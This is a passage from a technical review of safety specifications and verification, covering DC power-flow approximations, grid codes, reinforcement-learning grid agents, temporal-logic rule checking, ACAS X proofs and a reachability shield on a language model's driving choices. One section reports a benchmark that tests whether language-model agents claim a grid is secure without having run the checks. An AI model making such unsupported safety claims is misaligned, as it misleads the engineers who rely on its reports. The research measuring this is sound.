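This equation is linear, so computers can solve it for large networks very quickly. It is also fairly accurate for active power under normal conditions. Replacing sin θ with θ changes the result by about 0.5% at an angle of 10 degrees and about 5% at 30 degrees. If the voltage at both ends is 0.95, the actual flow at a given angle is about 10% lower than the formula gives.

The omissions matter more for the safety limits. Since every voltage is fixed at 1.0, the model cannot detect a voltage outside its band. It also leaves out reactive power, so the line in the earlier example, which is full at 80 megawatts and 60 megavars, appears to have 20 megawatts to spare. It leaves out losses too, so total generation always equals total demand.

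*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (Baker, 2019) proves that no DC solution satisfies the full alternating-current (AC) equations, because the DC model omits line losses. The proof adds up the balance equations for all the buses. In the DC model, all the power that enters a line arrives at the other end, so the flows cancel and total generation equals total demand. In the AC equations, some power is always lost, so generation has to exceed demand. For example, if a city uses 100 megawatts and the line to it loses 2, the DC solution generates 100 megawatts when the grid needs 102.

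The result holds if at least one line carries power, each customer's active and reactive demand is fixed, resistances and reactances are positive, and the network equations are symmetric, meaning each line appears the same from both ends. These conditions are mild, but the result does not quantify the error. In Baker's simulations of a 14-bus test network, the gap between DC and AC generation grew with demand.

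In practice, operators add the losses back, for example by letting one generator make up the difference. Baker argues that the DC solution's voltages and angles still don't satisfy the full equations after this correction. This claim is about the whole DC solution, including voltages fixed at 1.0, so the generator outputs alone may still be achievable with different voltages and angles.

### How operators repair a DC plan

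A real grid always obeys the laws of physics, so it either reaches some set of flows or loses supply. *Optimally Linearizing Power Flow Equations for Improved Power System Dispatch* (2025) models the usual sequence, in which operators send the DC plan to the generators as target outputs and automatic controls then adjust those outputs until generation covers demand and losses. The resulting flows and voltages may still be outside their limits.

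Operators therefore test the plan with the full equations first. Baker cites a report by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that many operators adjust the DC plan repeatedly until it passes. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses* (2021) adds that when the software finds no workable state, operators must manually override some of the market's decisions, which usually raises costs. In its tests, checking a DC plan with the AC equations often revealed violations, including large overloads on lines next to the generator that had to make up all the losses.

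Johnson and Shin estimated the smallest workable repair to the DC plan. On a public collection of test networks, the repair changed generators with 15.6% of total capacity on average, and the repaired plan cost 1.10% more than the best AC plan. On one network with 6,515 buses, the repair changed 152 generators, and the repaired plan cost 1.95% more. These figures probably understate the size and cost of a repair in practice, because the method can adjust voltages and reactive power freely and uses the whole solution to choose which generators to change. Johnson and Shin conclude that markets should use the AC equations directly. This would also keep prices consistent with what the generators actually do.

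### Rules for single plants

Grid operators do not own most power plants, so they cannot control every setting that affects the limits. Grid codes, the technical conditions for connecting to a grid, therefore set requirements for each plant. One is ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Another is voltage support, supplying or absorbing reactive power to keep the local voltage near its target.

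Ride-through rules exist because some solar and wind plants reduced their output or disconnected during brief disturbances, as nobody had programmed their inverters to support the grid. In *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), the regulator FERC approved NERC's *PRC-029-1*, a standard for plants that use inverters. NERC writes reliability standards for North American grids. The standard defines a "must ride-through zone" by how far voltage or frequency departs from normal and for how long. Inside the zone, a plant has to stay connected and keep operating, with exceptions such as when it must disconnect to clear a fault. Owners had to complete their first design evaluations by October 2026, according to ESIG's *January 27 2026 meeting recap* (2026).

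A plant may disconnect after more than four voltage deviations within ten seconds. This rule protects the plant's hardware, but it applies to each plant separately. Suppose the ten solar farms from the earlier example all comply, and a storm causes five voltage dips in ten seconds across the region. All ten may then disconnect at once, and the grid cannot cover the loss.

Voltage can also fall below its band even when every plant meets its own requirement. If five plants must each be able to supply 60 megavars of reactive power, they can provide 300 in total, which is not enough if a line fails and the region needs 400. Spare reactive power elsewhere may not help, because it does not travel well over long distances. Voltage control was an issue in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

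Plants whose old hardware cannot meet parts of the standard can get an exemption until the owner replaces the hardware. FERC has ordered NERC to assess how the exemptions affect reliability, because this effect cannot be determined from rules that apply to each plant separately. Checking whether the grid is safe requires simulating disturbances in a model of the whole network that uses all the plants' actual settings.

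### What learned controllers train on

Researchers have begun to use reinforcement learning to train software agents to run simulated grids. The agent tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The rules of the simulation and the rewards then serve as the agent's specification.

In 2019, the French grid operator RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Most of them use Grid2Op, a simulation package that RTE developed. Every five simulated minutes, an agent can switch lines, rearrange connections inside a substation or, in later competitions, change generator outputs. The run ends if a customer or generator becomes disconnected, the grid splits into parts, or the power flow equations have no solution. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), which describes one of the competitions, explains that a line disconnects automatically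 if it stays overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes.

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the agents are responsible only for keeping lines within their ratings. The simulation controls voltage and balances generation with demand. The basic rules do not require the grid to be ready for any failure, but later competitions added an opponent that disconnects lines.

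| Layer | Treatment in the basic Grid2Op environments |
|---|---|
| Power balance | Included, but the simulation maintains it |
| Line ratings | Included |
| Voltage band | Voltages calculated, but no protection against violations |
| Frequency limits | Omitted |
| N-1 criterion | Partly covered by surprise line failures in some versions |
| Stability after a fault | Omitted |

The last row follows from the time step. Faults develop in seconds, while the simulation normally calculates one steady state every five minutes. According to Grid2Op's documentation, users can connect a more detailed simulator, but the package focuses on decisions people make over minutes.

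*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on Grid2Op with two explicit sets of safety constraints. The first requires that generation never falls short of demand and that no part of the grid becomes cut off. The second requires the number of overloaded and automatically disconnected lines, summed over every step of a run, to stay below a threshold. With a threshold of 10, a month with nine brief overloads would count as safe. A real line rating is meant to hold at every moment, but common learning methods can handle totals more easily.

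RL2Grid tests unexpected failures by disconnecting lines at random. An agent that survives them may still have spent hours in states where a different failure would have caused a blackout. A complete N-1 check of the 59 lines in RL2Grid's 36-substation grid would test the loss of each line at each of about 8,000 steps a month, or roughly 470,000 cases. Marchesini and colleagues list exhaustive N-1 testing among the improvements needed before real use.

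On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best agent kept the grid running for 99% of a simulated month, aided by a rule that left the grid alone whenever no line was above 95% of its rating. On the larger grids tested, no agent averaged more than 29%. On the smallest grid, agents trained with the safety constraints did worse and overloaded lines more severely than agents trained without them. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task too hard to learn. The experiment used one standard learning method, so other methods might do better.

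Some newer work adds safety requirements that earlier work lacked. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) adds a constraint on the share of buses with voltages outside their allowed band. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a runtime shield that blocks actions predicted to load a line above 98%, but the shield does not check voltage.

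The 2023 L2RPN competition asked agents to judge their own readiness for failures. At each step, an agent could raise alerts for certain lines. An alert meant that the agent did not expect to keep the grid running for a set period, such as an hour, if that line failed, and no alert meant that it did. If the line then failed and the grid collapsed, the agent scored 2 points if it had raised the alert and lost 10 if it had not. It lost 1 point for a needless alert. This scoring discourages overconfidence, but only about the lines that the opponent attacks.

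### Agents that report on grid security

Language-model agents can make the same kind of mistake in a written report. An engineer might ask one which failures would endanger the grid, and it could answer fluently without running the calculations. Mylonas and colleagues designed *PowerAgentBench-SS* to test for this. They use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that an unsafe case is secure.

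The agent receives grid data, a set of analysis tools and a limited number of detailed checks. The benchmark logs every tool call. After the agent submits its report, a hidden program recalculates the results and credits only the findings that the agent had checked.

The first trial used a standard 39-bus network with 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible pairs of failures. Each agent could check 80 pairs in detail and had to report the 20 most dangerous. Two quick ranking tools helped it choose which pairs to check. The researchers ran each agent on eight versions of the network with different demand and generation. The table gives the share of the 20 worst pairs that each agent both checked and reported.

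| Agent | Average checks used | Worst 20 pairs found, checked and reported |
|---|---|---|
| Script that checks pairs of heavily loaded lines | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1% |

The language models mostly failed by missing dangerous cases rather than by inventing results. GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5 and Mistral-Nemo had checked every pair they reported. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between versions of the network. None of the language models tried to make the grid safer by changing generator outputs, although they had a tool for it. A script that did so reduced the severity of the worst cases by about 8%.

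The trial is a weaker test of false-safe claims than the benchmark's aim suggests. Its formula for the false-safe rate treats any dangerous pair missing from an agent's report as a claim of safety. The trial counts the worst 5% of pairs, 52 in all, as dangerous, but an agent can report only 20. Even a perfect agent would therefore miss at least 32 of them, a false-safe rate of about 62%. Mylonas and colleagues define this rate but do not give it in their results. The trial also uses the DC approximation and checks only for overloads and disconnected areas, so an agent could find all 20 of the worst pairs without detecting any voltage problems. The researchers acknowledge that the trial does not replace a full AC analysis, and they plan to add one.

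A stricter design would prevent unsupported claims from reaching the operator. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose that an agent may report a number only if a trusted solver produced it and the result passed a separate check. If the check fails, the agent tries again a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer. In their tests, an agent built this way repaired 17 of 39 grids with problems after a failure and reduced the total number of violations by 52.3%. The rule's reliability depends on the check, and one based on the DC approximation would pass a plan whose voltages were far outside their allowed band.

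## Checking that a specification says what was meant

A plan can pass an automatic check and still be unsafe if the rule behind the check is wrong. Software can find some errors in a rule by analyzing its formulas alone. People can find others only by comparing the formulas with what was wanted, and experiments show that even people trained in logic often get this comparison wrong.

### Three automatic checks

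A set of rules is consistent if at least one behaviour satisfies all of them at once. Here are two rules for a motorway trip, with speeds in km/h:

G (speed ≥ 60)

F (speed = 0)

The first requirement sets a minimum speed that must always hold, and the second requires the car to stop eventually. Each looks reasonable alone, but no drive satisfies both, because "always" includes the end of the trip. The author probably meant the minimum speed to apply only on the motorway.

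Realisability is a stronger requirement. A specification is realisable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the surroundings do.

G (red light → stopped)

G (ambulance behind → moving)

These two rules are consistent, because the car can follow both on the many drives where no ambulance comes up behind it at a red light. But the car controls neither the light nor the ambulance, and when this does happen it has to break one of the rules. A realisability check finds the conflict by treating the surroundings as an opponent, much as in the calculation of a safe set. It also finds rules that require knowing the future, such as one that makes a car brake a second before the car ahead does.

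Engineers can repair an unrealisable specification by relaxing a rule or adding an assumption about the environment. For example, no operator can keep the frequency within half a hertz of normal if any number of power stations may fail at once, but an operator may be able to if the specification assumes that no loss exceeds the reference incident. An assumption can also hide the problem. If the specification assumes that ambulances never approach red lights, the two rules above pass the check, but real ambulances will still approach from behind while the car is waiting at a red light.

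A rule is vacuous if it is true only because its condition never arises. Suppose an engineer writes this rule for a large solar farm on a 400-kilovolt network:

G (voltage > 440 → absorb reactive power)

Suppose a rule requires a controller to absorb reactive power whenever the voltage exceeds 440. The engineer means 440 kilovolts, but the software records voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so the number stays close to 1. Every controller therefore satisfies the rule, including one that never absorbs reactive power. A verification tool can detect this by replacing the requirement to absorb reactive power with something impossible, such as "1 = 2", and testing the system again. If the system still passes, the voltage condition never arose. Some of the German motorway rules passed on the drone recordings because their conditions never arose either.

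None of these checks can find a missing constraint. The train specification that assumes braking of 0.8 metres per second squared passes all three, because it is consistent, the on-board computer can satisfy it, and trains do approach red signals. But it doesn't account for leaves on the rails, which can weaken braking. A specification that only requires a car to avoid collisions and to stop when a sensor fails can also pass, although the car may stop in front of a fire engine.

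Passing checks for basic errors is weak evidence that a specification correctly states even the constraints people wrote down. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a program that translates English into linear temporal logic. Of the formulas it produced, 86.2% had correct syntax, allowed at least one behaviour and were not trivially true. Only 27.8% of all the formulas meant the same as the correct formula, so at least two thirds of those that passed the checks were wrong.

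### Two versions of the same rule

Another method is to write a rule twice, in different notations, and look for situations in which the two versions disagree. Wan, Wang and colleagues did this in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (2024) for a Chinese rule against changing lanes several times in a row. They use "consistency" to mean agreement between a formal rule and the text of the law, not between one rule and another. For consistency between rules, they cite Beck, Eiter and Krennwallner (2012), whose work on finding and repairing contradictions in traffic regulations did not cover how vehicles drive.

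One version of a lane-changing rule says that a car may not cross two lane lines in the same direction within ten seconds, unless it crosses one in the other direction in between. Its drafters chose the ten seconds themselves, because nobody could apply the rule objectively without a number. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles* that even formalised rules may contain vague terms and lack numerical values.

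Wan and colleagues wrote the rule as a temporal logic formula and then as a state machine, a diagram of situations such as "crossing the left line" or "recently moved left", with arrows for the possible changes between them. They compared the two using a model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of states. The check covered 25 simulated seconds in one-second steps, reached 16,666,625 states, and found no disagreement.

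They then tried a faulty formula that prohibited any second move to the left within ten seconds. A car that goes left, right and left again breaks this formula but not the intended rule. The model checker found that the formula disagreed with the state machine and also failed a separate test written for this case.

The comparison depends on the state machine being right. The same team wrote both versions, so if they misread the law, the two could agree and both be wrong. Wan and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee the state machine's accuracy, but argue that people can easily compare a diagram with the law. Both versions also let a car weave left, right and left within ten seconds, and comparing them cannot show whether lawmakers would approve. Each rule also needs its own state machine, and a complex one can take hundreds of lines of code. Even so, a second notation is useful for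 finding slips, as it was when researchers rewrote RSS for a theorem prover.

### How well people read formulas

Engineers often argue that formal rules are safer than neural networks because people can read the rules and see what they permit. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do this, using 62 participants from the general public and formal methods research groups. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

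The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player, and the red players never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of STL rules for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

- The rules are valid, because every path that satisfies them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no path satisfies them.
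- The rules are invalid, because some path satisfies them and still loses.

The second answer describes an inconsistent specification, which software can detect. The third describes a specification that lacks a constraint or has one that is too weak.

On average, participants got 45% of the answers right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, and always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

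People were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous error. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. Such a path shows that blue can win, but a specification is valid only if it rules out every losing path.

Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how well they did. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score higher. They were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a specification is right.

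The 45% comes from a game that differed from engineering work, so it does not estimate how often engineers approve bad specifications. The game was new to all participants, who earned 67 cents for a correct answer and faced no penalty for a wrong one. Engineers usually know the system they are checking, and they can use simulators, ask colleagues and take days over it. Even the experts may have had little practice at the task, because formal methods researchers seldom check specifications by hand. In other ways the game was easier than real work. The opponents stood still, the formulas had at most 49 symbols, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning.

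### Whether practice helps

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested a standard teaching method, having learners produce examples themselves. It recruited 55 people for a similar game. Two groups had to draw paths before answering. They had to draw three paths that satisfied the rules and won before calling a specification valid, or one that satisfied the rules and lost before calling it invalid. One of these groups got immediate feedback on whether each path satisfied the rules. A control group answered without drawing paths.

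| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time. The overall average of 65% cannot be compared with the earlier 45%, because this study offered only two answers and guessing would score 50%. The figures also leave out eight people who gave up.

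The drawings help explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the rules. But when a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They had probably found winning paths and taken them as proof that the specification was valid. One participant used a better strategy, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

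The study covered a single session, so it does not rule out benefits from longer training. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show people edge cases, such as paths that satisfy the rules by the smallest margin. They also propose testing lawyers and compliance officers, whose work involves finding behaviour that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose.

### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied which parts of linear temporal logic people misunderstand. They tested students in a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each direction of translation.

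| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas went worst in every group, and it is the step that creates a specification. The most common error was to leave out "always". Without its G, the speed limit from the first section is just

v ≤ 13.9

This formula applies only to the first instant, so a car that sets off slowly and then drives at 100 km/h satisfies it. The formula would pass all three automatic checks because it is consistent and realisable, and it has no condition that might never arise.

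Many people also wrongly thought that "x until y" still holds if y never happens. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 made this mistake when they translated formulas into English. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the pedestrian rule quoted earlier. Some also believed that x has to stop being true once y begins, which the definition does not require.

The students did better when they only had to decide whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. In 2021, 64 of their 513 answers (12%) showed an identifiable misreading.

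### Questions that separate two formulas

Examples can reveal errors that are hard to see in a formula. Reimann and colleagues wrote their STL formulas for critical driving scenarios with a tool that displays example signals for a formula. They found the tool useful for correcting their drafts, even though they had backgrounds in logic.

A drive that satisfies both the intended rule and a mistaken version cannot show which one the author wrote. A distinguishing query therefore uses an example on which two candidate formulas disagree. For instance, one version of the earlier rule about emergency vehicles at a red light lets the car cross the stop line to make way, and the other requires it to. If an ambulance is waiting behind and the car stays at the line, the car satisfies the first version and breaks the second. A traffic lawyer can judge whether that behaviour is acceptable without reading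 either formula.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that automates this process. The program lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the examples the user has judged so far. It picks one as its current guess and constructs a sequence of events on which that guess and another formula differ. The user accepts or rejects the sequence, and the program discards every formula that disagrees with the answer. It repeats this until all the remaining formulas mean the same as its guess.

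In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point, the program's candidate formula requires a delivery at some time after every pickup. An alternative formula also prohibits a second pickup before the delivery. The program shows the user the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", the user rejects it, and the program switches to the alternative. It finds the right formula after 16 judgements if the user first gives a hint in plain English, and after 20 without the hint.

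Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, each chosen from a set of up to 5.1 million. When the program compared its guess with every rival formula, it found all 36 targets and needed, on average, fewer than seven questions in addition to ten starting examples.

However, a computer simulated the user in these tests and always judged correctly. If a person gave one wrong answer, the program would discard the right formula. Real users may also struggle to judge a bare list of events, or disagree with each other. Trials with people would show how often these problems occur.

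Examples also have a theoretical limit. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (2026) compares "p happens eventually" with "p happens within n steps". A sequence in which p first happens after step n separates the two, but a larger n needs a longer sequence. Someone who accepts trains arriving after 10, 30 and 60 minutes may still want a two-hour deadline. Roy and Huang avoid this problem by limiting the size of the formulas, which works only if the intended rule is within that limit.

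### What correct syntax leaves open

Language models can translate English requirements directly into logic, the step at which Greenman and colleagues found the most human errors. The models rarely make mistakes of syntax, but that is a low standard. Both of these formulas have correct syntax:

G (red light → stopped)

G (stopped → red light)

One specification might require a car to stop at red lights, while another lets it drive through them and prohibits stopping anywhere else. A syntax check can't determine which was meant, because it covers only whether the symbols are in a permitted order. Software can guarantee a permitted order by letting the model choose only symbols that fit.

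The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the temporal logic formulas models write are syntactically valid, but it found no study of open-ended tasks in which fewer than 10% of the formulas had the wrong meaning.

The remaining errors can be hard to spot. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a formula that looked like a normal if-then rule but was true in different circumstances from the requirement. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives an aerospace example in which GPT-4o wrongly required an output to change at the same instant as the operating mode. Without examples to follow, GPT-4o translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. Newer models do better, but *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) still found that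 accuracy falls as the correct formula becomes more complex. The length of the English sentence predicted accuracy less consistently.

### Twenty rules about a solid white line

In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tested translation on 20 German rules about solid white lines, taken from court decisions. GPT-4.1 had to write each rule in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. Prolog rules of this kind state what is prohibited in a given situation and have no operators for time.

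They compared three methods. Translating the original wording directly, with 19 worked examples in the prompt, gave 12 correct rules (60%). Starting from a simplified, more regular English version gave 11 (55%). The third method used no examples but had the model first identify who may or may not do what, then describe the traffic scene, and only then write the code. This gave 15 correct rules (75%). With only 20 rules, a lead of three is weak evidence that the staged method is better.

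The staged method also makes the model write down the unstated facts that a rule depends on. For example, a rule against using the oncoming lane to overtake depends on the road having at least two lanes and on overtaking normally involving a lane change. A lawyer can check such statements without reading Prolog.

### Several translations compared

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses distinguishing queries but has a language model answer them instead of the user. Two models, each run at two settings, produce four candidate formulas. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of the event sequences the formula allows, and finds sequences on which the formulas disagree. A language model judges which of these sequences fit the English text, and the generating models revise their formulas until they largely agree.

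Saha and colleagues first cleaned four existing test sets. In one of them, 76% of the test questions also appeared in the training data. They also made strict versions of two sets by removing sentences with more than one reasonable meaning. One was an instruction to go to one place, then to a second and stay there, which does not specify whether a robot may visit the second place before the first. The table shows how many formulas had exactly the right meaning.

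| Test set | NeuroSTAR | Same models, prompted once with examples |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL (robot instructions) | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| SynthNL (generated from eight patterns) | 75.8% | 76.5% |
| SpecNL | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| LangNL | 94.1% | 89.7% |
| ConfoNL, strict | 96.4% | 93.4% |
| SynthNL, strict | 100% | 97.4% |

Comparing candidates raised scores by a few percentage points on most test sets. Removing ambiguous sentences made a larger difference on SynthNL, raising the score from 75.8% to 100%. Many of the apparent translation errors were therefore reasonable readings that differed from the one in the test set. Engineers cannot delete ambiguous sentences from a traffic code, so someone has to choose how to read them.

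### The Virginia driving code

The system's next test used 108 sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words, compared with nine for the ConfoNL instructions. The four initial candidate formulas all had the same meaning for 86.7% of the ConfoNL instructions but only 25% of the Virginia sections. After revision, the system settled on a formula for 107 sections, but one of those formulas was true of every possible drive.

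Nobody had written correct formulas for these sections, so the researchers used a partial test. For each of the other 106 formulas, software found a shortest sequence of events that broke it, and human reviewers decided whether the sequence also broke the law. It did in 89 cases (84%). A formula that fails this test is wrong, but one that passes may still allow many things the law prohibits.

The law on making way for emergency vehicles requires drivers to pull over as quickly as traffic and road conditions permit, and to stay there until the emergency vehicle has passed. Saha and colleagues present their formula for this law as an example of the system's strengths, but it translates "as quickly as" conditions permit as "eventually". A car could ignore an ambulance, drive on for an hour and then stop on the shoulder, and it would still satisfy the formula because the ambulance would have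 passed by then. The partial test can miss this error, because a car that never stops breaks both the formula and the law.

Saha and colleagues found that the main limitation was vocabulary. A language model had drawn up a list of 352 terms for the formulas, such as "the car is on the shoulder", but the list left out many distances, speeds and named places. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists specific behaviours, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The system reduced it to

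G (¬ aggressive driving)

All four candidates drew on the same list of terms, so comparing them could not reveal what the list had left out.

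## Checking that a system meets its specification

Once people have agreed on a specification, engineers still have to show that the system meets it. Any guarantee they produce is conditional:

if the model is accurate and the assumptions hold, the property holds

The property comes from the specification. If an assumption fails, as it did for the train on wet leaves, the guarantee no longer applies, even if the proof is correct.

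Engineers use four main methods to check a system.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical model and the property | A proof for every case the model covers, or no answer |
| Reachability analysis | A model, the starting states, and limits on what others may do | All the states the system could be in at each moment |
| Search for counterexamples | The system, its code or a simulation, and the property | A situation that breaks the rule, or none found |
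| Runtime shield | A proposed action, the current state and a model | The same action, or a replacement |

### Proving that advice to pilots is safe

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for large aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, the system advises the pilot to change or keep the vertical speed, for example "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It never advises a turn, and the pilot flies the aircraft. The advice comes from a large table of scores rather than a neural network. The designers calculated the scores from a probabilistic model of encounters, with a heavy penalty for near-collisions and a small one for each alert.

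Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when collision-avoidance advice to pilots is safe. Advice is safe if the two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically of each other at the same time.

The table divides encounters into more than 29 million regions, which is too many for a direct proof. Jeannin and colleagues instead defined a safe region for each piece of advice. It contains the positions and speeds from which no near-collision can happen, however the pilot follows the advice within the permitted limits. They proved these regions correct with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that researchers later used for RSS. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a compact form, which in simplified notation is:

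(initial conditions ∧ safe start) → no collision at any later time

The theorem lets the system change its advice any number of times, provided that each new piece of advice passes the safe-region test first.

The result depends on a model of the pilot that follows the FAA's design. In this model, the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds of the first advice, then accelerates up or down at a quarter of gravity or more. If a stronger instruction follows, the pilot starts to comply within 3 seconds and accelerates at a third of gravity or more. Until the pilot complies, the aircraft may accelerate up or down within a set limit.

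Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 10,000 feet apart, and approaching head-on at a combined 800 feet per second (about 880 km/h). They come within 500 feet horizontally after about 11.9 seconds. ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the pilot climbs at 1,500.

| Pilot's response | Height gained after 11.9 s (feet) |
|---|---|
| Starts to climb at once | 258 |
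| Flies level for 5 s, then starts to climb | 133 |
| Accelerates gently downwards for 5 s, then starts to climb | 71 |

The last response, with a downward acceleration of 2 feet per second squared, leads to a near mid-air collision. The pilot model allows this response, so the encounter is outside the safe region for this advice, even though most pilots would probably get through it safely.

The proof also assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the intruder keeps its vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions weaken the guarantee. Because the proof assumes that the pilot follows the system's advice, it does not cover a pilot who follows conflicting advice from air traffic control. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS, an earlier collision-avoidance system, gave advice that conflicted with air traffic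 control's.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, remove the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may turn, climb or descend in the least helpful way, and prove that, from suitable starting states, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The proof must still assume a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy is certain to work against a more agile aircraft.

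### Where ACAS X differed from the safe advice

Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with version 13 of the ACAS X table, which stores scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advice. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

The first check tested whether each piece of advice would be safe if the pilot followed it for the rest of the encounter. It covered the roughly 196 billion combinations in which the system had not just given any other advice. In about 15 billion of them, the table's advice failed although other advice would have passed.

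In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, and is descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot changes anything, the two aircraft pass more than 400 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once and ACAS X does not change its advice, the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of the aircraft's height as they pass. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

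Many of the 15 billion failures were less serious. The designers told Jeannin and colleagues that the test was too strict, because ACAS X is designed to start with mild advice, to avoid disturbing pilots, and to strengthen it later if necessary. The researchers therefore developed a weaker condition, which also accepts advice that a later instruction can still make safe. The table failed this condition in between 32 million and 899 million combinations, or at most 0.14% of the total, depending on the assumptions about how the pilot reacts.

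The remaining cases are more worrying, because later advice may not be able to correct the first. In one, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advice is to keep descending. Even the strongest descent that ACAS X can then request is too slow to get the aircraft out of the intruder's path, whereas advice to climb would have worked.

The proofs show that meeting the conditions is enough for safety, but some advice that fails them is also safe, so a failure does not prove that a collision would happen. Passing does not prove that the advice will be safe in flight either. ACAS X interpolates between the stored combinations in flight, and the comparison did not cover the values in between. The comparison also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe it as a thorough test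 of the table, not a verification of it.

### Filtering a language model's driving decisions

Reachability analysis calculates all the states a system could be in at each future moment. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can speed up or brake at up to 6 metres per second squared will have travelled between 7 and 13 metres after one second. If its chosen action is to slow down at 0.2 metres per second squared or more, the range is 7 to 9.9 metres. If the vehicle ahead could by then occupy everything beyond 9 metres, the safe range shrinks to 7 to 9 metres. If that vehicle could occupy everything beyond 6 metres, the car cannot carry out the action safely.

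Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, use this method to filter the decisions of a language model. Software describes the surrounding traffic in words, and the model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate" and "move to the right lane". The software then translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate" becomes

G (acceleration > 0.2)

and "move to the right lane" becomes

F G (in right lane)

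which means that the car eventually enters the lane and stays there. Starting with the model's first choice, the software calculates which states the car can reach while carrying out the actions without hitting anything. The car uses the first pair that leaves at least one reachable state at every time step. If all three pairs fail, it follows a backup plan, such as braking to a standstill.

In one example, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second and the user had asked it to drive faster. The language model, GPT-4o, first chose to accelerate into the right lane, which left no reachable states after 2.4 seconds because of the vehicle ahead. Its second choice, moving right without changing speed, also failed, but slowing down in the same lane passed. When Lin and colleagues added formal traffic rules to the check, slowing down failed too. The car was going too fast to keep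 a safe distance without braking abruptly, and another rule prohibits abrupt braking without a reason, so the car used its backup plan and stopped.

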